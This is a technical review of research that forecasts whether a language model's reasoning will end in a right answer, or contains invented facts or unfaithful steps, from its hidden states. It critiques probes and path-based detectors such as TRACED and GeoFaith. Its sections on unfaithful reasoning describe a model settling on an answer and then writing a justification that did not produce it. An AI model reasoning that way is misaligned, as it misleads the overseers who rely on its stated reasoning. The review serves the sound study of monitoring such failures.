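| Method | What it uses | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TRACED | progress and stability of the path | 0.74 |
| Linear probe | last token's hidden state | 0.71 |
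| SAPLMA, a small neural network | hidden states | 0.71 |
| Chain of Embedding | changes from layer to layer | 0.61 |
| CoT-Kinetics | changes from layer to layer, and entropy | 0.57 |
| Average log-probability | output probabilities | 0.55 |
| Entropy | output probabilities | 0.55 |
| Perplexity | output probabilities | 0.52 |

TRACED's advantage over the simple probe is about 0.03. With DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B on fables, though, TRACED scored 0.719 and the probe 0.718, each with a margin of error of about 0.02. Jiang and colleagues report this 0.001 difference as a significant improvement, but it has no practical importance.

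Some of the baseline scores also look unreliable. Perplexity decreases as average log-probability increases, so by the paper's definitions the two should rank chains in the same order and get the same AUROC, but their scores differ in all 24 comparisons. All seven baseline scores for Qwen3-4B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, are multiples of 0.02. An AUROC is the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect chain that a method ranks correctly, so this pattern suggests a test set with only 25 or 50 such pairs, or 10 to 15 chains, although the paper describes an evaluation set of 200 samples. With so few pairs, ranking one differently would change the score by 0.02 to 0.04, so the probe's higher score there (0.76 against 0.71) is also weak evidence.

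Jiang and colleagues label a chain correct if its final answer is right, regardless of its reasoning. They check answers by automatic matching and use a Llama model to judge unclear cases. On a four-option question, a chain with faulty reasoning still has about a one-in-four chance of being labeled correct. TRACED therefore separates right from wrong answers, but how well it separates sound from unsound arguments is untested.

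### Length, difficulty and the visible text

The seven baselines don't include answer length, which is a serious omission because the progress score falls with length even for a random walk. Progress alone also accounts for much of the method's performance. For DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, it averages 0.74 across the six sets, compared with 0.71 for curvature alone, 0.79 for both together and 0.76 for the linear probe.

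Jiang and colleagues plotted the distance between the ends of the path against the number of tokens on logarithmic scales. A random walk gives a slope of 0.5 and a straight path gives 1. The slope was 0.82 for correct chains and 0.53 for incorrect ones. This is better evidence than the progress score because it compares chains of similar length. However, they say that each point averages all chains within 10,000 tokens of its nominal length, although the points are only 200 tokens apart. If that isn't a misprint, neighbouring points share most of their chains and the slopes mean little.

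They also report that performance hardly varies with a problem's difficulty. They measure difficulty by the number of steps in the reference solution, so the test doesn't control for the length of the model's answer.

Gjølbye and colleagues show that correcting for length can reverse a result of this kind. They correlated the difficulty of each problem with the directness of the path, which is the distance between its ends divided by its length. Without correction, paths were less direct on harder problems. After the same length correction they applied to their dimension counts, paths were more direct on harder problems in programming, mathematics and logic puzzles. In programming, the median corrected correlation was 0.41 for models trained to reason and −0.04 for ordinary ones. In mathematics, the medians were 0.05 and −0.11, both close to zero. Because models get harder problems wrong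 more often, a similar correction could weaken or even reverse the link between progress and right answers.

Differences between questions create a similar problem. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) uses the geometry of the full path to predict whether an answer is right, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 on questions kept out of training. But it uses three answers to each of only 86 questions, and for most questions all three were right or all three were wrong. A predictor can therefore score well by recognising which questions a model can handle, without distinguishing good reasoning from bad. With ten answers per question, Jiang and colleagues could have compared right and wrong answers to the same question, but they report no such comparison.

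Comparing single steps reduces the influence of total length. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) finds no significant difference between correct and incorrect solutions in the distance from the first step to the second, but incorrect solutions move a significantly shorter distance from the second-last step to the last. The difference therefore appears late, near the final answer.

It is also unclear how much of this is visible in the chains' text. Jiang and colleagues explain wrong reasoning as "hesitation loops", in which the model switches between exploring and reflecting. They assign each token to whichever of three word lists gets the highest vocabulary score: reflection ("wait", "recheck"), exploration ("but", "however") or certainty ("therefore", "then", "first"). By this measure, incorrect chains moved from exploration back to reflection 37% of the time and correct chains 25%.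 The comparison doesn't include the natural baseline of counting these words in the visible text.

Jiang and colleagues also used the two scores in training. They trained small Qwen models on mathematics, rewarding correct, properly formatted answers, and in one version added a bonus for high progress and low curvature. On school mathematics problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 71.2% with the bonus and 67.8% without it, and the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 44.0% with it and 39.7% without. These gains suggest the scores are useful in training. But the bonus also favours short answers, so a fair test would compare it with a plain reward for brevity.

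## Forecasting from the first hidden states whether an answer will be right

TRACED scores a chain of thought after the model has finished it. A forecast near the start would be more useful, because a system could abandon a failing attempt before generating the rest. Since 2025, several studies have reported that a simple classifier can make such forecasts from the first few tokens of reasoning. Most of this evidence comes from comparing answers to different questions, and much of it may therefore reflect how hard each question is.

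### How to build the probe

To build a probe for eventual correctness, a researcher has a model answer many questions and labels each chain y = 1 if its final answer matches the reference and y = 0 if not. From each chain, the researcher takes the hidden state h at one layer and one position, such as the fourth token of the reasoning. The probe then computes

p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

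where p is the estimated probability that the answer will be right. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise the average of −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p), plus a penalty on the length of w. The penalty matters because a state often has more coordinates than there are chains, and a linear rule can then fit any labels, even random ones. The same recipe with other labels can detect invented facts.

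Only scores on new questions are evidence that a probe can predict whether an answer will be right. If answers to the same question appear in both the training and the test data, the probe can learn which questions the model gets wrong. Kirin (2026) reports in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* that this kind of leak inflated the results of an earlier paper on the same model.

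The usual score is again AUROC. If each right answer is paired with each wrong one, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the probe gives the right answer the higher probability of being correct.

### Forecasts after a few tokens

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied models that write long chains of reasoning containing several intermediate answers. They cut each chain at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", had a Gemini model mark the answer in each piece as right or wrong, and trained a small network, or probe, to predict that mark from the last-layer state at the end of the piece. Across six models and four question sets, the probes' AUROC was mostly above 0.7. The probes transferred well between two sets of mathematics problems but less well to logic puzzles, where one trained on school mathematics had an AUROC of 0.56.

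They then tried states from earlier in each piece, before the model had written the next answer. With an 8-billion-parameter model on the MATH competition problems, the probe's accuracy peaked at 79%. It was about 14 points lower a tenth of the way through a piece, 10 points lower halfway through and 5 points lower just before the end. But about 77% of the pieces had a right answer, so always guessing "right" would be nearly as accurate as the probe at its best. The model gave about seven intermediate answers per question, so most of these early states come after it has already answered at least once.

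David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, forecast whether an answer would be right from the start of the reasoning chain. Qwen3-8B answered 1,500 MATH questions, half of them easy and half hard. A linear probe on the average of the last four hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning and stayed around 0.8 beyond 100 tokens. A predictor using next-token entropy and text length reached only 0.59 after eight tokens.

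The token limit complicates this result. David stopped every answer at 512 tokens, which left 566 of the 1,500 unfinished. About 620 answers were wrong in total, so if most unfinished answers counted as wrong, the probe was largely predicting whether a solution would fit within the limit. Kirin found that the limit can matter a great deal. In its test on school mathematics, 61% of a small model's answers counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens, compared with 94% of its readable answers with a limit of 448.

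Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes on 100 MATH problems. On 89 chains from Qwen2.5-3B, the state at the end of the first reasoning step gave an AUROC of 0.787 (95% interval 0.634 to 0.840), and the last token's state gave 0.800. They therefore describe the first step as reaching 98% of the full-trace performance. It reaches 83% of the paper's headline figure for this model, 0.95, which comes from a different evaluation with 200 problems. On a distilled reasoning model, which is trained on the chains of a larger reasoning model, the first step gave 0.686 and the full chain 0.852.

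### How much of the forecast is difficulty

In David's data, a probe could score well just by recognising hard questions. The model solved 85.1% of the easy questions and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a forecast based only on which half a question came from would have an AUROC of 0.77, not far below the probe's 0.84. The probe scored 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half, but these scores may still partly reflect difficulty and topic, because each half mixes two difficulty levels and several topics.

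Hidden states contain information about difficulty. Gjølbye and colleagues predicted the difficulty of programming problems from the hidden states of reasoning models as the models wrote solutions. After the researchers removed the effect of length, a linear probe explained between 22% and 37% of the variance at its best position.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, sets out the problem as a formula. Some of the pairs behind an AUROC compare answers to the same question, while others don't. If λ is the share that do, then

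AUROC = λ · AUROC(within questions) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between questions).

A score that depends only on the question is the same for every attempt at it, so its within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5. When a study has only one attempt per question, as David's does, λ is zero and the overall AUROC includes no within-question comparisons. In *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, a test split has about 17 questions with three answers each, so at most 34 of its roughly 650 pairs of a right and a wrong answer compare answers to the same question.

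Bulut tested the size of the effect on a public set of 192,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1, where a difficulty score that used none of the answer's text reached an AUROC of 0.873. Bulut also rebuilt a published four-token probe as closely as possible. Its AUROC was 0.849 with all questions pooled, but 0.496 on attempts at the same question. The within-question score was indistinguishable from chance at all ten positions Bulut tried. A probe trained specifically to compare attempts at the same question picked up a small average signal, concentrated in three problems that the model rarely failed.

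The drop also appears in other models. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, sampled 32 answers per question from each of four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. These are the average AUROCs of ordinary correctness probes:

| Question set | Across questions | Within a question |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.66 | 0.51 |
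| Logical deduction | 0.72 | 0.52 |

One combination kept its score: a distilled reasoning model on school mathematics, with 0.63 across questions and 0.62 within them.

Yuan and colleagues also controlled for difficulty by sampling five answers to each of 50 problems and comparing the probe's error scores for right and wrong answers to the same problem. In four models, wrong answers scored 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations higher. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.69, well below the headline figure of 0.95. In the distilled reasoning model, right answers scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

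### What the visible words give away

The visible text and the weights determine every hidden state, so someone with both could in principle work out any information a state contains about the outcome. Comparing a probe with a text classifier therefore shows only which one extracts that information more easily. A weak text classifier can make a signal seem to exist only in the hidden states when a better classifier could find it in the text.

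Yuan and colleagues report that a text classifier scored 0.590 and the probe scored 0.787, and they call the gap concealment. They trained the classifier on word frequencies in the text of the first step. The hidden state also reflects the question, which the model had already processed. The gap could therefore come from the question, the simplicity of the classifier, or both.

Kirin's study makes the comparison fairer. Its main model, Ouro-RLTT, is a looped transformer with 2.6 billion parameters, which applies the same 48 layers four times to each token. The questions give a few facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Kirin averaged the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the answer, taking three layers on each of the four loops, and kept only answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. These are the scores on 412 test answers, 45 of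 them wrong:

| Information used for the forecast | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of the 48 tokens (surface features) | 0.515 |
| Word frequencies in the prompt and the 48 tokens | 0.641 |
| Length of the prompt and of the required proof | 0.686 |
| Hidden states | 0.758 |
| The same text, read by a fine-tuned DeBERTa model | 0.770 |

The hidden states look clearly better than the first two rows, but they have no measurable advantage over DeBERTa, a text model that Kirin trained for this task and added in a later version of the paper. That match depends somewhat on how the answers are labelled. When Kirin labelled each answer by the first conclusion it stated instead of the last, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 while the probe scored 0.777.

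To test difficulty directly, Kirin generated 1,164 new questions that needed longer proofs. Predictions from token probabilities and six facts about the question scored 0.681, and predictions from hidden states scored 0.683. Combining all of these inputs raised the score to 0.734, but the interval for the increase, −0.006 to 0.109, included zero.

When Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe still scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 test pairs. Difficulty can't explain this result, but the visible words can, since a word-frequency classifier got 75%. In most pairs the wrong answer stated its conclusion sooner, and the probe did well only on those pairs (76%, against 52% on the others). The first 48 tokens may therefore show that the model is about to answer too quickly. The same test gave 53% on school mathematics and 57% on another version of Ouro, neither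 clearly different from chance.

### Forecasting an outcome without having the answer

Even a perfect forecast wouldn't show that the model has already worked out the answer, because a probe could predict success by detecting which questions are easy.

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) tested whether the answer is available early in a chain of thought. Qwen 2.5-3B wrote chains of thought for 200 school mathematics problems. Garcia cut each chain after every step and asked the model for its final answer without further reasoning.

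| Reasoning the model had written | Accuracy, 3B model | Accuracy, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| One step | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Two steps | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Three steps | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Four steps | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Whole chain | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Of the questions that the 3B model eventually got right, it could answer only 3.5% correctly after one step. Yuan and colleagues' probe scored 0.787 after one step on the same model. The two studies used different problems and may have divided chains into steps differently, but the contrast suggests that the probe was predicting success long before the model could state the answer.

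Garcia also gave the model growing portions of a correct chain that it had not written. Its accuracy rose from 0.05 after one step to 0.77 after four and 0.99 with the whole chain. The written steps therefore contribute information that the model needs and doesn't have at the start. This fits the view that the visible context is the full state.

A hidden state could contain an answer that the model fails to express when asked for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) looks for such answers by patching, which means copying a hidden state from one computation into another. It copies single states from chains of thought into runs in which the model answers without reasoning. On average, 17% of the states from Llama 3.1 8B and 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B made the model give the right answer. So some single states carry enough information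 to produce the answer, but most don't. These averages cover the whole chain, not just its beginning.

A model's success rate can rise partway through its reasoning without any sudden insight. Bulut cut reasoning chains from two small models at various points and let the models write up to 1,024 more tokens. Ministral-3 3B appeared to have a breakthrough midway through some problems, after which it usually succeeded. But with 4,096 more tokens, it solved the same problems from the first 16 tokens of the chain. The apparent breakthrough was the point where the remaining work fitted into the 1,024-token budget. When Bulut compared partial chains with fresh starts that had the same total number of tokens, only 1 of 178 problem-model pairs met the criteria for a chain whose value a restart couldn't match.

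### Why the error signal is called diagnostic

Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using their probe to improve answers. They conclude that its signal is diagnostic and not causal, meaning it indicates errors but can't be used to correct them.

- **Steering.** They shrank or reversed the component of each hidden state along the probe's direction while the model was writing. Accuracy rose by at most 4 percentage points, and the strongest setting lowered the 3B model's accuracy by 6 points.
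- **Selecting.** They generated up to 12 answers per question and kept the one with the lowest error score. With 12 answers from the 3B model, this gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. In 88% of cases at least one of the 12 was right.
- **Retrying.** They asked the model to revise its answers. Always retrying lowered accuracy by 3 points. Retrying only the answers that were really wrong raised it by 1 point.
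- **Patching.** They copied states from right answers into wrong ones. Replacing the states lowered the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and an equal blend of the two lowered it to zero.

These experiments show that the probe is a poor tool for repair, but they don't rule out a causal role for what it detects. A hidden state depends on the text that produced it, so a state copied from another answer may conflict with the rest of the context. Patching could therefore fail even if the error signal were important. The retrying experiment is a weak test of the probe, because retrying barely helped even with perfect knowledge of which answers were wrong.

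The selection result fits the difficulty explanation. If the error score mostly reflects the question, it will be nearly the same for all 12 answers and can't help much in choosing between them. The patching tests on the 7B model are an exception to the pattern of failure, since subtracting the error direction raised accuracy from 33% to 47%. But all the reported 7B percentages match fractions of 15, so the gain may be only two more right answers.

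Directions learned by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question may work better. He et al. train one such direction for each phase of the reasoning. While the model writes, they push the hidden state along that direction whenever its score falls below the level typical of successful chains. They report that this changes outcomes and describe it as causal evidence. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction and found no consistent improvement, though these tests were small and used directions from earlier probes.

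### What later states add to an early one

Like Anderson's map from the first state to the last, a probe on one early state leaves out most of the path. Few studies compare such a probe with a method that uses the whole path, and the differences they find are small. For Yuan and colleagues' 3B model, averaging the probe's scores over all steps gave an AUROC of 0.827, against 0.787 for the first step and 0.754 for the last. The interval around the first-step score includes 0.827.

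*Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* measures the shape of the path directly, in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Using only the first 20% of each answer, its AUROC for predicting whether the answer was right was 0.88, 0.77 and 0.88, respectively. Using the whole answer raised the AUROC to 0.85 for the middle model and 0.90 for the largest, but left it unchanged for the smallest. A feature that reflected only the question would also show little change as the answer grew.

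Bulut and Kirin each tested whether the early path improves a forecast based on the question itself. Bulut fixed the analysis in advance and summarised the first 512 tokens of each chain in 15 numbers, including entropy and the geometry of the hidden states. Adding them to facts about the question changed the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85, with an interval for the change from −0.054 to 0.167. The test was too small to exclude a moderate benefit. On the second set of logic questions, Kirin started with a forecast that already used the last prompt token's state and the question's features. Adding the average state over the prompt and the first 48 tokens raised the AUROC from 0.709 to 0.758, with an interval for the increase from 0.008 to 0.089. At least on this task, the early reasoning therefore improves the forecast beyond what the state at the end of the prompt provides.

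Researchers may underestimate the benefit of using paths because of how they line them up. One solution may only restate the problem in its second step, while another does the main calculation there. He and colleagues therefore assign steps to phases by their relative position, so that the first and last steps of all chains line up. They report that this ranks answers to the same question better than ordinary probes do. The relative position depends on the total number of steps, so a forecast made before the chain ends has to estimate the alignment.

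### Stopping a chain or changing its course

The clearest practical use is to stop once the model has produced an answer that is probably right. Zhang and colleagues checked each intermediate answer with their probe and ended the chain when the estimated probability that the answer was right passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the model used about 24% fewer tokens, and its accuracy on MATH fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. With a threshold of 0.9, it used 19% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers was up to 5 percentage points less accurate than using the probe for the same number of tokens. This use doesn't require a forecast, because the answer is already in the text when the probe evaluates it.

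*DyCon* (2026) tries to find the earliest point at which a reasoning chain has reached the right answer. It trains a recurrent network on the whole sequence of hidden states up to each step. The network predicted this point fairly accurately and saved many tokens, but it often responded to phrases such as "Final answer" and "In conclusion" rather than to the solution. The natural baseline would be to search the visible text for those phrases.

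*What Am I Missing?* (2026) reroutes a chain before it ends. When the probe's score is low, the model stops to ask a question and a teacher model answers it. The probe's predicted probabilities roughly matched the actual success rates. It predicted best when it had the states from both before and after the question, which is modest evidence that a change between two states can be more informative than either state alone.

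A system could also start several answers and finish only the most promising ones. Kirin simulated this on 180 difficult logic questions by generating six answers per question, keeping the two that the probe scored highest after 80 tokens, and returning the better-scoring of those. Accuracy was 45.6%, higher than for 95% of random selections of two answers. Finishing three answers and returning the one the same probe scored highest gave 40.6%, but the interval for the difference included zero. Early selection also used slightly more tokens per question (868 against 814).

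Whether a system should stop, continue or restart depends on the kind of failure. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) distinguishes wrong reasoning chains in which one step made success impossible from those in which another attempt would succeed. In an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, an ordinary correctness probe missed 81% of the failures caused by an irreversible step and 47% of those that another attempt would fix. A probe trained differently on the same states instead missed a larger share of the fixable failures. No single probe located the failing step more accurately than a rule that used only the length of the chain.

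## Detecting invented facts and unfaithful reasoning from the path

A model can reach the right answer even when its text contains an invented fact or a step that doesn't follow, so an early prediction that the answer will be right can miss both faults. A hallucination is confident false content. *Hallucination Basins* (2026) defines it as fluent text that is highly probable under the model but not grounded in the context. Reasoning is unfaithful if the stated steps don't support the answer or didn't produce it.

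Reasoning can be unfaithful even when it contains no invented facts. A model may settle on an answer and then write a sound argument for it. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) proposes altering an intermediate step and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. Reading the text can't replace this test, because the argument looks the same whether or not it led to the answer.

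Invented facts and unfaithful reasoning are worth catching while the model writes, because a false sentence joins the context and every later step can build on it. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) notes that the hidden state behind a token exists before the system commits to that token, so a probe could warn of an error before the token is written. When tokens are sampled, though, the same state can lead to a right or a wrong token, so the probe can only estimate the risk until it has the next state.

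### A method with a spatial and a temporal signal

*Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces GeoFaith, which scores a finished chain of thought on a spatial axis (position in hidden-state space) and a temporal axis (the order of the reasoning steps).

For the spatial signal, Lv and colleagues take the hidden state at the last token of the reasoning from one intermediate layer and reduce it to 256 principal components. The encoder of a variational autoencoder compresses these components to 32 numbers, and its decoder reconstructs the components from them and gives an expected error for each coordinate. They use several decoders and add the disagreement among them to the expected error. The uncertainty U is the average logarithm of this total, and it is low when the state resembles those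 in the training collection.

For the temporal signal, they cut the reasoning at full stops and line breaks. After each piece, they append the model's own final answer to the text so far and average the next-token entropy over the answer's tokens. The resulting sequence, H₁, H₂ and so on, should fall as the reasoning narrows down the answer. Within a short window, the penalty is

P = 0.5 F + 0.3 S + 0.2 O,

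where F is 1 if H changes by less than 0.1 per step on average, S is 1 if the latest change exceeds 1, and O is the share of successive changes that reverse direction. GeoFaith averages P over the chain, puts U and P on a common scale, and gives the chain the score −U − P.

GeoFaith computes U from one hidden state and P from output probabilities. Its score therefore doesn't track how hidden states change from step to step, although the title refers to latent dynamics. P also requires the final answer, so GeoFaith can't flag a problem while the model is still writing.

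The penalty is also high for reasoning that has settled. Once H stops changing, F adds 0.5 in every window, whereas moderate swings up and down add at most 0.2. If H starts at 2, it can fall by 0.1 per step for at most 20 steps, so a long chain is penalized even if its reasoning is sound.

### Who decides which steps are faithful

Lv and colleagues built their collection of faithful and unfaithful reasoning chains from RFEval, a benchmark of 7,186 problems, each with a reasoning trace that contains a deliberate flaw. They describe the labels in two ways. In one, a chain is faithful if its reasoning agrees with its answer and inserting the flawed trace changes the outcome appropriately. In the other, a chain is faithful if the model was given only the problem, and unfaithful if it was also given an answer hint or a hallucinated response.

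Under the second description, the label records what was in the prompt. Hidden states reflect the prompt, so the separation in the paper's UMAP plots could come from the inserted text. UMAP also tends to produce false clusters. The autoencoder trains without the labels, apparently on both kinds of chain, so a low U means that a state is typical of the collection, but not necessarily faithful.

Lv and colleagues had GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-32B label every step of the chains that their own trained models wrote. The judges saw the question, the correct answer, the model's answer and the whole chain. They were told to count any uncorrected calculation error as unfaithful, so the labels partly measure accuracy. In the paper's example of an unfaithful chain, the model finds that the smallest squared distance from a curve to the origin is 16, then gives 16 as the distance instead of 4. The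 answer is wrong, but it plainly comes from the stated steps.

On an audit sample of 200 chains, the judges' average score had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human ratings, close to the 0.88 between two human experts. So the judges apply the instructions much as people do, but neither judges nor people can see whether a step produced the answer. Lv and colleagues acknowledge this limit and claim only "observable faithfulness", meaning that the visible reasoning is valid, grounded and consistent with the answer.

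### Scores against simpler detectors

Three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters scored chains from two benchmarks of reasoning quality. These are the AUROCs averaged over the three models:

| Method | MATH | Olympiad problems | LogiQA (logic) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoFaith | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| SAPLMA, a small network on one state | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Linear probe on one state | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
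| Output entropy | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Chain-of-Embedding, layer to layer | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

GeoFaith leads SAPLMA by 0.045 on average and entropy by 0.13, without the correctness labels that both probes need. But its largest leads over the probes, on LogiQA and TruthfulQA, are the least certain. The probes' reported false-positive rates on these two datasets are all multiples of 1/18 and 1/23 respectively, which suggests that the test sets had only 18 and 23 chains of one class. With so few chains, chance alone can shift an AUROC by about 0.07. GeoFaith's rates don't fit these fractions, so Lv and colleagues apparently tested it on different chains.

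Most of the performance comes from the single state. With Llama-3.1-8B, U alone averages 0.713 over the four sets, compared with 0.718 for SAPLMA. P alone scores 0.609, slightly above plain entropy at 0.591. Combining U and P gives 0.756, so the order of the steps adds about 0.04 to the score from one state.

### Using the score as a training reward

Lv and colleagues don't steer the model by changing its hidden states. They add the GeoFaith score to the reward in reinforcement learning, where the basic reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B, averaged over four question sets:

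| Reward | Accuracy | Steps judged faithful | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 46.9% | 54.7% | 3,500 |
| With the spatial signal | 45.2% | 49.7% | 3,200 |
| With the temporal signal | 46.2% | 47.5% | 1,900 |
| With both | 51.8% | 57.0% | 1,800 |

Each signal alone made the model slightly less accurate and, according to the judges, less faithful; only the combination helped. A 4-billion-parameter model also improved with both, from 69.6% to 73.9% accuracy. These gains are averages that rest partly on small test sets. The competition mathematics set appears to have 40 questions, since every accuracy on it is a multiple of 2.5 points, and the smaller model's gain there would be three questions.

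The temporal signal nearly halved the length of the answers, as we would expect from a penalty that builds up in long chains. It was not compared with a plain reward for brevity, and neither was TRACED's bonus for progress. Accuracy and judged faithfulness both fell when the GeoFaith score was weighted too heavily, so the score is useful only as a supplement to checking the answer.

### Detectors that use the change between layers

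Several other detectors do measure change in hidden states. On the layer axis, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, average the states of all answer tokens at each layer. With h₀ to h_L for these averages, one version of their score is

(1/L) Σₗ ( |hₗ₊₁ − hₗ| / |h_L − h₀| − A(hₗ, hₗ₊₁) / A(h₀, h_L) ),

where A is the angle between two states. The first part is the length of the path divided by the distance between its ends, and the second measures how much the state's direction changes. A higher score should indicate a right answer. The score needs no training, which makes it cheap and avoids the need for labels. But A is an angle between positions and not between steps, so a large common offset in the states makes it small whatever the text.

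Wang and colleagues tested it with seven models on six question sets, covering mathematics, reasoning, general knowledge and reading comprehension. They report that for Qwen2-7B, the features of right and wrong answers don't overlap in any of four domains, which would give an AUROC close to 1. Lv and colleagues' re-run gave AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.62, about as low as in the comparison with TRACED. Different datasets may explain some of the gap, but a general difference in shape would have appeared in the re-run too.

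*ICR Probe* (2025) trains a detector on how much attention and the feed-forward part each contribute to the change in the hidden state at every layer. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compared it and other layer-change detectors with a linear probe on a single state, that of the last token. Three models read factual and invented answers from TruthfulQA and two dialogue datasets. The linear probe, trained with a strong penalty on its weights, had an average AUROC of 0.952 at the best layer. The differences between neighbouring layers gave 0.810, the shape of the path through the layers 0.773, and *ICR Probe* 0.578.

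Lee and colleagues also examined what the probe detects. They subtracted the average state for factual answers from the average for invented ones, and the resulting direction alone detected invented answers with an AUROC of 0.834. Removing it reduced detection to chance. If the difference is mostly a shift in position, subtracting each layer's state from the next may cancel part of it. Lee and colleagues caution that they tested some methods outside the setting their designers intended.

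These results also help in judging the small leads reported in other papers. Strengthening the weight penalty on one last-layer probe raised its AUROC by 0.032, from 0.889 to 0.921. GeoFaith's average lead over SAPLMA is only slightly larger than that gain.

### A detector that uses the change between tokens

*HD-NDEs* (2025) works on the token axis. It takes the last-layer state at every token, reduces it to 1,024 dimensions, and draws a smooth curve Y through the points. A second state z then follows the equation

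z(t) = z(0) + ∫ f(z) dY,

where f is a trained network. Each movement of the hidden state therefore pushes z, and a classifier reads the result.

Probes on the last token may struggle to distinguish two sentences that differ in one early word and then continue identically, because their final states may be nearly the same. This weakness motivates detectors that use the path. *HD-NDEs* tested this with about 2,100 short statements on companies, science, cities and inventions, using GPT-4o to produce nearly identical statements with the opposite meaning. This version of the detector averaged 0.76 over the four topics and six models.

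| Detector | Path | AUROC | Single-state probe | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Embedding, in the tests of GeoFaith | layers | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Differences between neighbouring layers | layers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Differential equation, short statements | tokens | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

On four question-answering sets, where *HD-NDEs* deliberately paired very different answers, its lead over the probes shrank to less than 6 points. This fits the method's motive, but it doesn't show that the movement between states matters, since a detector that averaged the states of all tokens would also pick up the altered word. Shuffling the order of the states would test this, but the study has no such control. It also has no text classifier for comparison, though a detector could do well by finding the negation in false statements like the paper's example, "The earth doesn't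 orbit the sun".

### New topics and new models

When *HD-NDEs* trained on three topics and tested on inventions, its three versions each lost less than 2 points of AUROC. A single-state probe at the key token lost less than 1 point (70.2 to 69.4), so this stability isn't unique to path-based methods. The test is easy because all four topics use the same kind of short statement.

Larger changes in the data reduce detectors' performance much more. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that both linear probes and more elaborate methods performed near chance outside their training distribution. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports that detectors using individual neurons perform below chance when transferred. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the directions for invented answers had a cosine similarity of about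 0.12 between datasets, compared with 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories. A probe adjusted with 500 labelled examples from the new dataset still reached an AUROC of only 0.70, against 0.93 for a probe trained on that dataset.

*A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) reports a counterexample, a linear probe that transferred between two sets of news summaries with minimal loss of accuracy. The task in both sets is to find claims that the article doesn't support, so the transfer didn't test the probe on a new kind of falsehood.

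Some apparent failures to transfer come from the metric. *HalluScan* (2026) measured transfer by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of errors caught. In its data, 93% of scientific answers were hallucinated but only 2.5% of common-sense ones, so a detector that flagged everything would score 0.96 on the first and 0.05 on the second. AUROC doesn't depend on these rates within one dataset, but it does when datasets are pooled. The probe in *Grounding Probes* (2026) scored 0.894 on pooled tasks and 0.859 when averaged task by task.

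A detector trained on one model's hidden states is unlikely to work on another's, because the two models' coordinates don't correspond. *CHORD* (2026) moved three kinds of detector between Llama, Qwen and Ministral models whose hidden states have the same number of dimensions, and their accuracy dropped to nearly random. *Grounding Probes* avoids the problem by having one fixed observer model read text from any generator, though its probe works only with that observer. Using an observer also changes what a positive result means, because if a model that didn't write the text can detect the error, the evidence was in the text.

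Above all, a detector used while a model is writing has to work on text the model generates, not only on text it is given. Lee and colleagues found a direction that separated factual from invented answers in text that Qwen2.5-7B had read, then applied it to 817 answers the model wrote. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.943 on the given text, but the direction's AUROC on the generated answers was 0.477. *HD-NDEs* scores prepared statements, so its results may not carry over to a model's own writing either.

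### When the path is steady and the statement is false

A detector that looks for hesitation will miss errors the model makes with confidence. Lv and colleagues give an example in which a model is asked which compound a ruthenium catalyst would turn into a given product. The model wrongly describes the reaction as the addition of propene to a ring, rejects the right starting compound, and picks another. Entropy stays low throughout its reasoning. GeoFaith's flatness term penalises this chain of reasoning, but it would penalise a confident and correct one equally.

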